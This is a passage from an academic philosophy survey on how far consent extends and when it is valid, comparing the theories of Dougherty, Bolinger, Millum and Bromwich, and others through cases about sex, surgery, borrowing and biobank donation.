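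Tilton and Ichikawa can partly protect Jade by distinguishing conventions from widespread mistakes about them. In 2018 an Irish court acquitted a man of rape, partly on the grounds that the teenager who accused him had been wearing a thong. Some people may believe that sexy underwear conventionally signals consent, but Tilton and Ichikawa say it does not. *Consent Theory as Hermeneutical Injustice* (2025) likewise argues that influential stereotypes about consent and sex lead people to draw harmful inferences. So prejudice among the strangers on a dance floor does not by itself exclude Jade from Sam's invitation.

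This defence fails where the prejudice actually determines what people there take a yes to mean. Tilton and Ichikawa must then say that Jade kisses Sam without his consent, even though she does exactly what he asked. A defender of the view could disregard conventions that people can't reasonably be expected to accept. But that would add a moral test much like Dougherty's requirement that evidence be reliable, and scope would no longer depend on convention alone.

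A different problem arises when one person doesn't know about a convention, because convention and common ground then give different answers. For example, the host doesn't know her new district's custom that borrowers may bring their partners. If convention fixes the scope of her consent, the partner may come, but if common ground fixes it, the custom is irrelevant because she and her guest don't both take it for granted.

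Ellefson thinks gaps like this are ordinary. People interpret each other using their own assumptions, and they can't always tell which of these the other person shares. On Ellefson's view, this makes them responsible for updating their assumptions as the conversation goes on and for trying not to rely on any the speaker would object to. A guest who knows his host has just moved to the district should therefore not rely on the local custom.

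That seems right, and it shows a weakness in the comparison with "fortnight". Someone who uses a word knows that it has a public meaning and can look it up, but the new host has no reason to suspect that lending a house has any bearing on whether the guest may bring a partner. A drawback of relying on common ground, though, is that a guest who doesn't know the host is new can't tell that the custom isn't common ground, just as he can't tell what reservations a host has kept to herself. If he brings his partner, he exceeds her consent without being to blame.

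When there is no settled convention, Tilton and Ichikawa think it may be indeterminate whether consent covers an act, and that people who argue about it are partly arguing about which convention to have. Dougherty's principle still gives an answer in such cases, because it excludes an act when the evidence is too weak. The two views have much the same practical implications. On either, a visitor who can't tell whether people in this house put their feet on the coffee table should ask or keep their feet on the floor.

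### Whether a hearer can impose consent

An utterance's illocutionary force is the kind of act that a speaker performs in making it, such as a promise, an order or a request. According to the "constitution theory", which McDonald (2021) discusses in *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*, the hearer's interpretation determines this force, even when it conflicts with what the speaker intended. The theory might therefore seem to let a man turn a refusal into consent by hearing it as a yes.

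One of Kukla's cases makes the theory tempting. Celia manages a factory and has the authority to give orders, but her male workers are so unused to women in authority that they treat her orders as requests. Kukla argues that if they take themselves to be free to refuse, she has only made requests. It would be appalling to argue likewise that a woman who says no to sex has not refused if the man doesn't take her to be refusing.

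Harrison and Tanter (2024), in *Whose Uptake Matters*, accept part of the constitution theory but try to avoid this result. On their Social Constitution Theory, a man's interpretation can, under some conditions, make a woman's "no" a speech act of consent. They argue that we can still judge that he committed rape. They add that other members of the community also interpret what she said, and that these members' interpretation can override his and make her utterance the refusal she intended.

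The first part of this answer preserves the moral judgement by separating the speech act of consent from permission. But if consent releases someone from a duty, an utterance that leaves the man guilty of rape is not consent, and it is clearer to say that he *treated* her refusal as consent. The second part helps only if the community interprets her better than he does, since people who share his assumptions will not correct him.

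McDonald's own proposal, the "collaboration theory", gives the speaker more control. It holds that an utterance has a certain force only if the hearer shows how he has interpreted it and the speaker then shows that she accepts his interpretation. A woman who repeats her refusal has not accepted the hearer's interpretation of it as consent, so she has not consented. But McDonald also allows a speaker to signal acceptance just by continuing the conversation, which a frightened woman may do.

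A convention-based theory of scope doesn't need the constitution theory. Some philosophers have argued that pornography created a convention under which a woman's "no" signals consent. Tilton and Ichikawa deny that such a convention has ever existed, and agree with Samia Hesni that the men in these cases ignored women's refusals. "No" gets its meaning from the language the man and woman share. He can't change that meaning by misunderstanding her, just as a guest who thinks "fortnight" means a month doesn't change what the word means.

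## How much the consenter must understand

Theories of the scope of consent differ first over what the consenter must be aware of. If convention determines what a host's words permit a guest to do, she can give a permission without knowing it. If her intentions determine it, she can't, because she must at least have that kind of act in mind. Communicative theorists also require the guest to share her understanding. On Dougherty's evidential view, she can be mistaken about what she is permitting if the guest has good enough evidence of what she meant.

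Ignorance can put an act outside the scope of consent. Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, describes a man who wants to borrow a woman's canoe but expects her to refuse. He impersonates her canoeing partner and asks to take it, and she says "of course". Because she doesn't know who is asking, her permission is for her partner, and the impostor takes the canoe without permission.

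Ignorance can also make consent invalid, even when the act is exactly the one the consenter agreed to. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, describe a surgeon who persuades a patient to have an operation by lying about its risks. The patient knows who will operate and what she will do, and she does just that. His consent is still invalid, because her lie undermines the voluntariness of his decision.

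Consent is harder to assess when someone is wrong about a fact that matters to her decision but nobody has lied to her.

### A minimal requirement

The same two philosophers think that valid consent takes very little understanding. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich argue that a person needs to understand only:

1. that she is giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
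3. what she is being asked to consent to.

Without the first two, she isn't consenting at all. If Daria asks Ezra whether she may kiss him, and he says yes because he thinks she asked whether he is warm enough, he hasn't consented to the kiss. Similarly, a patient who signs a form must know that signing on that line is how one agrees.

The third element is more difficult, because nobody knows everything about an act. In a case called First Sex, Ezra has never had sex and tells Daria that he definitely wants to. Afterwards he doesn't see why people make so much of it. He didn't know what sex would be like, but his consent seems valid.

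Misconceived Consent describes Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist, Dr Llewellyn, gives him a form that sets out the risks, talks him through the main points and answers his questions. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. "Risks?" he says. He is sure the vaccine must be safe because she is a doctor.

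We can't say what these men needed to understand until we choose a description of the act. A clinician could describe a blood test as vaguely as "doing something to your body", or in as much detail as the speed and compass bearing of the needle. Millum and Bromwich choose the description that matters to the patient's rights. His consent changes what the clinician may do to him, so he must understand that change. He must know that she will put a needle into his arm and remove blood. If he thinks "draw your blood" means she will sketch it, he hasn't permitted the test.

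Ezra meets this requirement because he knows how and where Daria proposes to touch him. Miguel seems to meet it too, if he knows that Dr Llewellyn will inject him with an experimental vaccine. He can waive his right against the injection without understanding how dangerous it is.

This is hard to accept in Miguel's case, because codes of research ethics generally expect participants to understand risks. Millum and Bromwich reply that informed consent procedures also serve to protect patients' interests and help them decide well, and that both purposes may require more understanding than a valid waiver does. A doctor may also have a professional duty to help her patient make a good decision. Once Dr Llewellyn learns what Miguel believes, she should therefore explain the risks again before the next injection. But it seems wrong to say that she assaulted him with the first one, since she had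 told him everything and he had misunderstood.

### What the two people communicate

Millum and Bromwich test their requirement of a shared understanding with a case called Big Needle. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a muscle sample from Vincent's arm. The form describes the needle accurately, and she offers to show it to him, but he is squeamish and doesn't look. When she asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm, he agrees, imagining the thin needle of an ordinary blood test. She uses a much wider gun needle, which he would have refused.

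Two people can share an understanding without picturing the same thing. If Freya texts that she is waiting outside in her car, Massimo understands her even if he imagines a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. But they must agree on more than the general meaning of a word. Vincent's agreement to a needle doesn't cover a gramophone needle, even though that is also a needle.

The context narrows the word's meaning, and the doctor and patient may narrow it differently. Drawing on the philosopher Jennifer Saul, Millum and Bromwich distinguish what a speaker tries to convey from what her hearer takes her to convey. The speaker and hearer successfully communicate only what is included in both. Whether Vincent consented to the gun needle therefore depends on the category he and the doctor each had in mind.

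| What Dr Al-Bishi means by "needle" | What Vincent takes her to mean | What he permits |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | The gun needle |
| Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

In the first row, Vincent permits the gun needle even if he has never heard of one, because he has a layman's understanding of medical needles and a gun needle is a medical needle. His surprise at it is like Massimo's surprise at the Mini.

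The table also shows that failing to understand can affect the scope of consent as well as its validity. In the second row, Vincent gives valid consent to less than the doctor asked for, while in the third he gives no valid consent.

The test has the same weakness as other views that depend on what the consenter privately thinks. Dr Al-Bishi can't tell which row applies, and Vincent may not have settled whether he means medical needles in general. Millum and Bromwich accept that the doctor may be blameless even if his consent is invalid. Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle would give more weight to the accurate form and the offer to show the needle, so the biopsy could be within scope in all three rows. That is fairer to the doctor, but it lets Vincent permit something that he and the doctor never both had in mind.

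Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer ask why validity matters if the doctor may go ahead anyway. In their example, an owner mishears a request for her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower and says yes. They think the borrower acts permissibly in taking the blower, and that it matters little whether we say she consented. Millum and Bromwich answer that validity matters when someone can undo the result. If the borrower had asked to keep the blower and she had misheard him, she would have grounds to ask for it back, which she would not have if she had understood him and given it away.

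### Risks that nobody knows

Other philosophers require more understanding. On what Millum and Bromwich call the interests view, the consenter must understand every fact about the act that is relevant to her interests. On the inducements view, she must understand every fact that would sway her decision.

Taken literally, both views make valid consent almost impossible. Suppose the vaccine has risks A, B, C and D, but nobody has discovered C or D. Dr Llewellyn tells Miguel about A and B and warns him that there may be others. Miguel doesn't know facts that affect his interests and that would probably change his mind, but his consent seems valid. If this ignorance invalidated consent, nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug.

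If Dr Llewellyn knows about C and conceals it, Miguel's consent seems invalid, although he understands exactly what he did when she didn't know. Millum and Bromwich conclude that his understanding can't explain the difference. In their view, she has taken control of his decision by withholding something she had reason to think he would care about, which she couldn't do if she didn't know about C.

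Two variations support this explanation. In one, beards make Miguel extremely anxious, and he would have refused if he had known the study's lead investigator had one. Dr Llewellyn knows about the beard but has no reason to think it matters, so her silence doesn't invalidate his consent. In the other, she conceals risk C, but Miguel has already learned about it elsewhere. She disrespects him, but her attempt to control him fails and his consent is valid.

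The second variation seems to show that his knowledge matters, since his consent would be invalid without it. Millum and Bromwich can reply that it matters only because it protects him from her attempt to steer him. If nobody were trying to steer him, he could consent without it.

### Broad consent to a biobank

Donating tissue to a biobank is a harder case, because the donor doesn't even know which acts they are consenting to. Miguel knows that he will have an injection, but a donor who gives broad consent may permit studies that use methods nobody has invented yet.

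The needle case suggests that she can do this. Suppose she and the biobank both take "medical research" to mean any study of human disease. A new kind of genetic study then falls within that shared category, just as the gun needle fell within the category of medical needles. If she thought the biobank meant only cancer research, she permits only that, even if its staff meant something broader.

An example in Lazenby and Gabriel's *Permissible Secrets* (2017) also supports broad consent. Someone gives a bag of clothes to a charity shop, which sells them. He later finds that his favourite jacket was in the bag. He never intended to give away the jacket, but Lazenby and Gabriel have no doubt that he changed his rights over it, because he gave up his rights to the whole bag. A donor could likewise waive her rights against a whole class of studies without thinking of each one.

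The comparison is imperfect because the owner of the jacket could have looked in the bag, whereas a donor can't look through the next thirty years of studies. She is more like Miguel, who knew there might be undiscovered risks. She understands that she is permitting an open-ended class of studies, even if she can't list them.

Broad consent is limited by the category of research the donor agreed to and by what the biobank conceals. If its staff are already planning a study that they expect many donors to reject, and they hide this when they ask for tissue, they control the donors' decisions as Dr Llewellyn controlled Miguel's. If a scientist first thinks of the study ten years later, the staff hid nothing. The donor might still object and withdraw her tissue from further use, but that wouldn't show that her original consent was invalid.

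A form that permits "any use whatever" is more doubtful. A person could understand such a waiver and mean it, but donors who sign it in a hospital probably have medical research in mind. A communicative theorist should then conclude that they consented only to that.

### Deception about dealbreakers

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty defended a much more demanding claim about dealbreakers, the facts that would lead someone to refuse sex. He argued that a person who deceives someone into sex by concealing any dealbreaker has sex without her valid consent, and so wrongs her seriously.

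Most people disagree. They think it is very wrong to impersonate someone's husband but only a minor wrong to lie about one's job, hair colour or romantic intentions. Dougherty calls this the Lenient Thesis. His main argument against it concerns scope:

1. The rights that people waive are the rights they intend to waive.
2. In consenting, a person intends to allow only a limited range of possibilities, and many of the limits are implicit.
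3. If she objects to an event because of any of its features, it lies outside that range.
4. A person who conceals a dealbreaker conceals a feature to which she objects.
5. Therefore, she has not consented to what happens.

Suppose Riya pretends to like Owen's favourite band, and Owen would not sleep with someone indifferent to it. On this argument, he consents to sex with a fan of the band, which isn't what happens.

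The argument does not depend on Riya lying. In one of Dougherty's examples, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney has not consented to the skis being in her basement, but says that Candace is blameless.

Bromwich and Millum think this reply fails when dealbreakers are likely. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must check that he can make decisions, even if this means an expensive delay, because there is a substantial chance that he can't. When two near strangers are about to have sex, there is also a substantial chance that one of them would object to something in the other's past. Perhaps Riya would refuse if she knew how Owen voted, or what insults he used at school. If any such fact defeats consent,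 they should spend at least an hour going through the possibilities, or not have sex.

The view also makes it hard to distinguish violation from regret. Owen might hope for a deep spiritual connection and find the sex meaningless. If he would have refused had he known how it would feel, Dougherty's condition implies that he didn't consent. Dougherty could exclude facts about the future, but Bromwich and Millum think he would have no principled reason to, since people consent to future acts and care how they turn out.

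Later approval causes the reverse problem. Suppose Owen lies about being married, and Riya discovers to her surprise that she doesn't mind. If consent depends on what she would accept with full knowledge, her later approval seems to make her earlier consent valid.

Dougherty later replaced the 2013 view with the Due Diligence Principle. On that principle, the skis are within the scope of Courtney's consent because Candace's evidence supports reading Courtney as willing to store them, and nothing suggests that Candace should look into their history.

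### Which mistakes defeat consent

Manson also denies that consent depends on what someone would have decided with full knowledge, as his case of the man who pestered a woman after casual sex illustrated. He thinks Dougherty confuses permitting a particular person with permitting a type of person. If a woman puts out clothes with a sign saying "Free clothes for the homeless", a man with a home wrongs her by taking them. Suppose instead that she leaves a parcel for a shabby neighbour, with a note saying "Bob, these are for you", and Bob turns out to be a well-paid professor who takes no interest in his appearance. He doesn't wrong her by taking the clothes, because she gave them to him, though on a false assumption.

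Sexual consent is usually like the note to Bob. A woman who sleeps with a man because she thinks he went to Harvard has not given permission to everyone who went there. Her mistake explains why she consented to him, but it doesn't turn her consent into consent to a type. This reply works well when her assumption is unspoken, but less well if she tells the man that she will sleep with him only if he went to Harvard, because she has then addressed a condition to him in particular. Tilton and Ichikawa can say that this condition is part of the content of her consent.

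Manson also defends the "gradable voluntariness" theory, which treats some lies more leniently than others. On this theory, deception makes a decision less voluntary by degrees, and consent becomes invalid only past some threshold. When a man dyes his hair to look younger, the deception may decide whether a woman consents, but she might easily have wanted him anyway. A man who lies about his religion to a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with an outsider misdirects her much more. Manson measures the difference by possible worlds. In some worlds very like ours, the first woman knows the truth and still agrees, but the second woman does so in none of them. Manson claims to show only that Dougherty's objections to the theory fail, not that the theory is correct.

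Bromwich and Millum find the measure irrelevant. If a married man lies to a woman about being single, it doesn't matter that she would not have minded had her life been slightly different, because he deceived her in this world. Threats do come in degrees, but what matters is whether this victim could reasonably be expected to resist this threat, and other possible worlds don't settle that either. Manson could instead measure how much the man's being married matters to her, but he would still need to explain why her decision was voluntary enough even when the lie determined it.

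Their own explanation agrees with Dougherty about lies but not about the skis. A man who tells a woman he is collecting for child refugees, and keeps her fifty dollars, bends her will to his own as surely as if he had blackmailed her. Riya does the same if she has good reason to think the band matters to Owen's decision, lies about it, and succeeds. Candace doesn't, because she knows no more about the skis than Courtney does. People who find the Lenient Thesis obvious will still think this explanation is too strict about the band, but it doesn't require anyone to search for unknown objections.

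### What ordinary people count as consent

The Lenient Thesis is partly a claim about what most people think. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave members of the public short scenarios in which one person obtains another's agreement by fraud. The more than two dozen scenarios covered sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Most people thought that a deceived person could still have consented, in non-sexual cases as well as sexual ones.

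Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Sommers later found that, in cases involving sex, medicine and police entry to a home, participants were less likely to treat consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity to decide autonomously. Having that capacity but failing to use it made no such difference. This pattern fits Miguel, who could have understood the risks but didn't.

These results are evidence about how people are likely to interpret one another, so they matter to any view on which communication or convention fixes the scope of consent. They are weaker evidence about validity. A participant who says that a deceived patient "consented" may mean only that the patient said yes, or that the surgeon did the operation the patient agreed to. The participant may still think that the surgeon violated the patient's rights. Miller and Wertheimer's owner could say either "I guess I did agree" or "I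 didn't agree" about the lawn blower without changing her mind about what the borrower owed her. And even if most people do think that fraud leaves permission intact, they could be wrong.

### Secrets a person may keep

Lazenby and Gabriel keep Dougherty's idea that dealbreakers matter but deny that all of them do. On their account, a person knows enough to consent validly when she has everything that her claim-rights entitle her to know, and she needs nothing more. Where X consents to sex with Y, X has such a claim over a given fact when all four of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

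- (a) the fact is a dealbreaker for X;
- (b) Y doesn't have an interest in keeping it private that is strong enough to give Y a privilege to withhold it;
- (c) Y knows it, or is responsible for not knowing it;
- (d) X has not waived or forfeited the claim.

X has a right that Y not have sex with X while a dealbreaker of this kind remains undisclosed. Y can respect that right either by disclosing the dealbreaker or by not having sex with X, so it is not strictly a right to be told things.

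Condition (b) deals with facts that people should be free to keep to themselves. Emma was raped as a teenager and finds it extremely painful to talk about. Some men would refuse to sleep with her if they knew. If every dealbreaker counted, she would have to tell each new partner, in case he was one of them, and could never leave the past behind. Lazenby and Gabriel think her interest in privacy outweighs her partner's interest in knowing. They say the same of Joseph, a mixed-race man who passes as white in the United States in 1900 and would risk his job and perhaps his life by telling the truth. Jade would have a similar defence against prejudiced strangers on the dance floor.

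Condition (c) explains why an innocently ignorant person doesn't wrong their partner. Doctors tell Erik that he is permanently infertile, but through a medical anomaly he recovers. His partner would not have slept with him if she had known she could conceive. Erik couldn't have known that he had recovered, so he doesn't wrong her. Nigel, by contrast, promises a woman effective protection but uses a perished condom without checking its date. He should have checked, so her consent is invalid.

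The same condition makes silence as serious as lying in some cases. Ikuyo hears from a friend that Jean-Luc wrongly believes she is a Mormon, and that he would not sleep with anyone who isn't. She did nothing to cause his mistake, and he never asks. Lazenby and Gabriel think she seriously wrongs him by saying nothing.

Condition (d) explains why people needn't tell each other everything about themselves before having sex. Someone who asks no questions tacitly waives her claim to be told anything that her partner couldn't reasonably be expected to foresee would matter to her. Suppose Miranda would not have slept with Liam if she had known that he went to a private school, but she didn't ask. Liam has done nothing wrong, because hardly anyone cares about a partner's schooling. Now suppose Katie would not have slept with Julia if she had known that Julia was married, and she didn't ask either.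 Julia should have realised that her marriage might matter to Katie.

Lazenby and Gabriel call this an information condition, but it requires little understanding from the consenter. The receiver must take reasonable steps to communicate the facts, but the consenter need not grasp or believe them. If a woman tells a man that she doesn't love him, and he privately refuses to believe it, she has still met the condition. Like Bromwich and Millum, they make consent depend mainly on what the receiver does with what the receiver knows.

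The accounts differ when someone asks a direct question. Suppose a new partner asks Emma whether anyone has ever assaulted her, and she can tell that he will leave if she says yes. If she says no, she seems to control his decision with a lie, and Bromwich and Millum would have to explain why her control is legitimate. Lazenby and Gabriel allow her to deceive him if silence would give her away, though only as far as she must to protect her secret. Their verdict is better, but they don't say how to weigh privacy against sexual autonomy, and they expect the result to vary between societies. A person may therefore not know which of her partner's secrets could make her consent invalid.

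### Permission beyond what someone agreed to

Victor Tadros thinks that some deceived people haven't consented to what the other person does, but that it is permissible anyway. He explains this in a 2026 interview with Kate Greasley for the University of Oxford's series *Sexual Consent in the Post-#MeToo World*.

Tadros gives an example from Egypt, where he says women who have had sex outside marriage find it much harder to marry, so some lie about it. In his example, one of these women marries a man who says explicitly that he consents to sex only with a virgin. Tadros believes that intentions fix the scope of consent, so the husband's consent doesn't cover sex with his wife. But Tadros doesn't think she wrongs her husband, because what he agreed to was close enough to what he got and his reasons for caring about the difference were bad. In the University of Oxford interview, Tadros contrasts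 the husband with a man who learns the truth and says no, and on whom nobody may force sex, however sexist his reason.

Tadros uses "scope" here to mean what the husband agreed to. If "scope" instead means the range of acts that a consent permits, then Tadros is claiming that scope can be wider than content, a possibility that Chadha's rule excludes.

The contrast between the two men is less secure than it looks. A man who says "only if you are a virgin" has agreed to one thing and refused another. If a bad reason doesn't cancel a plain refusal, it isn't obvious why it should cancel a refusal that comes with a yes. The closeness of what he agreed to and what he refused can't explain this alone, because sex without a condom may be close to sex with one, but Bryson still violates Evelyn's consent when he takes his off. So the explanation must depend largely on how bad the husband's reasons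 are.

Lazenby and Gabriel reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a woman in a similar society has a right to conceal that she is not a virgin, because she would face stigma, poverty and dependence if people found out. On their account, the right depends on this danger, so a woman who could safely tell her husband the truth would have a weaker claim to keep silent. On Tadros's account, the husband's bad reasons would count against him whether or not she could safely tell him.

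## Whether scope can go beyond what the consenter controls

The views also differ on control. On the intention view, a host permits only what she chooses to permit, whereas on the conventional view she can permit things by accident. On Dougherty's evidential view, a person can consent only deliberately, but the scope of her consent can include acts that she never meant to allow.

### Deliberate consent with an accidental scope

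Woodard objects that nothing explains this mismatch. If nobody can consent by accident, it is odd that someone who consents to one thing can permit another by accident.

Suppose a guest asks his host whether he may bring his dog. She is listening through an earpiece to her sister, who wants to bring a boyfriend to dinner. The host says, "Yes, bring him along," and the guest thinks she is answering him. On Dougherty's account, she hasn't consented to the dog, because she wasn't addressing the guest. Now suppose she is talking to the guest but mishears "dog" as "Doug" and gives the same answer. This time she has deliberately consented to something, and the dog may be within the scope of her consent. Her mistake is equally innocent in both cases and the guest has the same evidence, but he may have permission only in the second.

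Dougherty accepts that the account would be more unified if people could also consent unintentionally, and is tentatively willing to change it, but doesn't find it plausible "that someone could appeal to negligent behaviour to justify sexual activity".

Woodard replies that Dougherty's account may already allow this. Suppose Alex asks Blake whether he would like Alex to "give neck" to him. Blake agrees, thinking the phrase means kissing his neck, but it means oral sex. Everyone they know uses the phrase this way, and Blake has laughed at jokes that depend on it. Blake has deliberately consented to something, and Alex has strong evidence that he meant oral sex, so the Due Diligence Principle seems to put oral sex within the scope of his consent.

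Dougherty could answer that Alex's evidence isn't good enough, since a mistake would be serious and Alex could easily ask in plainer words. That would protect Blake. But the same demand for evidence would usually protect someone who seemed to consent through carelessness, so Dougherty would no longer need a separate rule against accidental consent.

Woodard also points out that Dougherty recognises other wrongs besides acting without consent, such as acting with disregard. Dougherty could therefore accept that someone can consent to sex by accident, and use these other wrongs to explain why such cases seem troubling. This is less convincing, because Blake's main complaint would be that he never agreed to oral sex, and he could make that complaint even if Alex had been considerate throughout.

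A theory can remove the mismatch either by putting scope back under the consenter's control or by allowing that consent and its scope can both be accidental.

### Believing that one gives permission

Schaber (2025) argues in *Giving Consent* that a person's act is an act of consent if and only if she believes that she thereby gives someone permission to do or omit something. She doesn't need to intend to change anyone's duties.

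A person may believe that she is giving permission without intending to release anyone from a duty. Suppose a woman tells a pushy cousin "of course you can stay" just to end an awkward telephone call. She knows that her words give him permission, so she consents on Schaber's account, but it is less clear that she intends to release him from a duty. By contrast, the host with the earpiece doesn't believe that she is permitting the guest to do anything. Ezra, in the case from Millum and Bromwich, doesn't believe that he is giving permission either when he says yes to a kiss without having understood the question.

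Schaber holds that this account and Dougherty's have different consequences for scope. The natural extension of the account is that consent covers the acts the consenter believes she is permitting. Blake believes he is permitting a kiss on the neck, so he permits only that, however good Alex's evidence is. The host who pictures a golden retriever believes she is permitting the guest to bring his dog, so he may bring his Labrador. If she also silently objects to Labradors, the answer depends on what she thinks her words do. She has permitted the Labrador if she realises that "bring your dog" will let any dog in, but not if she thinks her silent exception takes effect.

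This removes the mismatch, because the consenter's beliefs determine both whether she consents and what she consents to. It also gives her a form of control that doesn't depend on her intentions, because she can avoid giving permission by not doing anything she believes would give it.

The account gives an implausible result in Patriarchal Marriage, where the wife thinks that her husband already has permanent permission. She doesn't believe that her invitation gives him permission, so on Schaber's condition she doesn't consent. The Intention Condition had the same result.

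The condition may also count too much as consent. In Bulgaria, people traditionally nod to refuse. Suppose a stranger there asks to take a tourist's chair, and she nods, believing that this gives him permission. She meets Schaber's condition, but the stranger has good reason to think that she refused. A defender could also require that others can recognise the act as consent, but then the tourist's belief would no longer be enough.

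Schaber denies that the account implies that a receiver can wrong a consenter without being able to know it. This is easy to accept in Blake's case, because Alex could find out about the mistake by asking. It is harder to accept when the receiver has no reason to ask and no way to find out. A defender of the account must then say either that the consenter's beliefs aren't the only thing that determines scope, or that an act outside the scope of her consent doesn't always wrong her. Both answers give the receiver's evidence some of the importance it has for Dougherty.

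### The argument from moral risk

Bolinger allows that people can consent by accident and argues that they need to be able to. The argument begins with an imaginary world in which nobody can give consent. In that world, surgery wrongs a person unless he stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that isn't strictly necessary but would probably improve his life. People often misjudge what they want, and he may not even be sincere. If she operates and he didn't want it, she will have seriously wronged him and will owe him compensation. She wrongs nobody by refusing, so a conscientious surgeon might well refuse, and Arnold would then go without the operation.

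Consent should solve this problem by letting Arnold take over the risk. Once he has consented, Beth doesn't wrong him even if he was mistaken about his own desires. But if consent requires an intention or some other state of mind, she is no better off than before, because Arnold can sign a form and say that he understands the risks without having that state of mind, and she can't check. Bolinger calls this problem "normative opacity", meaning that people can't tell what they owe each other, so they can avoid wronging each other culpably but not by accident.

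Bolinger models the solution on promising. Someone who says "I promise" without meaning it is still bound, because promises would be of little use if people could not rely on them. In the same way, a person can consent by communicating that she consents and not cancelling the message, whatever she privately intends. The receiver has permission unless his best available evidence undermines it. Bolinger claims only that a purely private decision is not necessary for consent, and leaves open whether such a decision can also amount to consent.

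The argument extends to scope, because behaviour communicates consent to some acts and not to others. Suppose someone tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow her car for the weekend and mentions where the key is. She wasn't really thinking and didn't mean to give permission. Bolinger thinks she can't complain if he uses it that weekend. She could complain if he kept it until Wednesday, since nothing she said covered that. On this view, whether she consents and what she consents to can both be accidental, for the same reason, so there is no mismatch between them.

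A mental theorist could reply that Beth needs only an assurance that nobody will blame her or hold her liable, not permission, and that a rule about excuses could provide that assurance. Bolinger answers that Beth is still deciding whether to operate. Arnold's consent gives her a reason to think the operation permissible, while the prospect of an excuse does not. A surgeon who relied on excuses would be trying to avoid blame, when she should be trying not to wrong her patient.

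This is a good answer, but communication can't remove all of Beth's risk. She can hear Arnold say yes without knowing whether his family has threatened him. The argument shows that consent should depend on observable facts where possible, but not that a receiver can always tell whether he has permission.

### Which behaviour may count

The same argument limits the behaviour that can communicate consent. The power to consent would not serve Arnold if he could give up a right through behaviour that he had no reason to recognise as consent, or that he could hardly avoid. Bolinger therefore adds two conditions:

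- **Public knowledge.** Most people in the community know that the behaviour communicates consent to the act in question, and reasonably expect others there to know it.
- **Avoidable cost.** Every member of the community can generally avoid the behaviour without undue cost.

Whether a convention can create permission depends partly on how much people would have to give up over a lifetime to avoid the behaviour it treats as consent whenever they did not consent. If a short skirt signalled consent to sexual touching, women who did not want strangers to touch them could never wear short skirts. Such a convention can't create permission, however many people follow it. The same is true of a convention that treats a lack of physical resistance as consent to sex, since resisting can be dangerous. A man who extracts a yes by threats does not gain permission, both because he has made refusal too burdensome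 and because he knows that the yes is no longer good evidence of what the other person wants.

The conditions for consent become stricter as the stakes rise. An easy, informal way to lend a car is useful, and people can usually put mistakes right. Mistakes about surgery or sex are much worse, and the person who did not mean to consent suffers most. Behaviour should therefore count as consent to either only if people can very easily avoid it, so that they are less likely to consent by accident.

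Bolinger's conditions explain the "give neck" case well. If many people in the relevant community don't know the slang, Blake's yes doesn't communicate consent to oral sex. Even if most do know it, Alex can't rely on that yes, because there is a real chance that Blake misunderstood and a plain question would get a much more reliable answer. Bolinger can therefore accept that accidental consent is possible in general while denying that it occurs here. So Dougherty's worry about negligence and sex no longer supports a rule that all consent must be deliberate.

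Adele's case is harder. She wanders into an auction and raises her hand, not knowing that people will take this as a bid. Bolinger thinks that the auctioneer may record her bid unless he can tell that she doesn't understand. If a stranger's ignorance always cancelled the signal, nobody at the auction could rely on it. Newcomers must learn the local conventions, announce their ignorance, stay away or accept the consequences. Adele can at least take back her bid once she realises her mistake.

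This makes sense if Adele can see that she is at an auction, because she then has reason to wonder what a raised hand means. It is less fair to the host who has never heard of her new district's custom about borrowers' partners. Bolinger's test is whether others may reasonably assume that a newcomer knows the convention. A guest who doesn't know that his host has just arrived may reasonably assume that she knows the custom, so she could permit the partner's visit without having had a real chance to avoid it. The custom would protect her control better if it bound her only when she had reason to look for it.

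### Who bears the cost of a mistake

For Bolinger, who bears the loss when a receiver misunderstands depends on what the consenter did. If she caused the mistake by behaving in a way that publicly communicates consent, she is at least partly responsible for it. So if a car's owner tells her flatmate to borrow it and he does, he owes her nothing for ordinary wear. If something else misled the receiver, as the mixed-up consent form misled the doctor, the receiver must pay compensation.

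The patient is as blameless as the receiver and did nothing to cause the mistake, though it may seem harsh to require a blameless receiver to apologize and pay compensation. Bolinger thinks this requirement matters especially where a bad convention misleads people. If the victims had to bear the loss, those most often misread would have less secure rights than everyone else. The requirement also gives receivers a reason to stop relying on the convention. Bolinger does not propose to make such mistakes crimes.

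The other views divide the burdens differently. On the mental account, the burden falls on the receiver whenever the consenter privately meant something narrower than she said, unless she misled him on purpose and so, as Renzo argues, forfeited her claim. A theory that requires uptake also burdens the receiver when he reads too much into her words, and it burdens the consenter as well, because her attempt to give permission fails if he doesn't understand her. On the conventional view, the burden usually falls on whoever doesn't know the convention.

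Under Dougherty's principle, the consenter bears the burden of a misunderstanding when the evidence was good enough and the receiver did all the checking he should have done. This is close to Bolinger's rule, but the two can give different results when the evidence comes from other people. Suppose an owner says "take the car", and a friend who knows her well wrongly assures the borrower that she means the sports car and not the old estate car. Under Dougherty's principle, the assurance could help bring the sports car within scope, because it is evidence of what she meant. Bolinger counts only what the owner communicated. That seems fairer, since she can control her own words but not what her friends say about them.

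### Setting conditions

A consenter has the most control over scope when she states its limits. If a host says "bring your dog, unless it's a Labrador", and the guest understands her, bringing his Labrador is outside the scope of her consent on all four views.

Chadha distinguishes two ways of setting such limits. A person can waive some of her rights and keep others, or she can make her consent itself conditional. A host who says "stay for the week, but don't bring the dog" restricts the scope of her consent. If the guest brings the dog, he wrongs her, but he may still sleep in the house. She might instead make her consent conditional by saying, "If you find a kennel for the dog, I consent to your staying." If he finds no kennel and brings the dog, she has not consented to his stay, so he wrongs her just by moving in.

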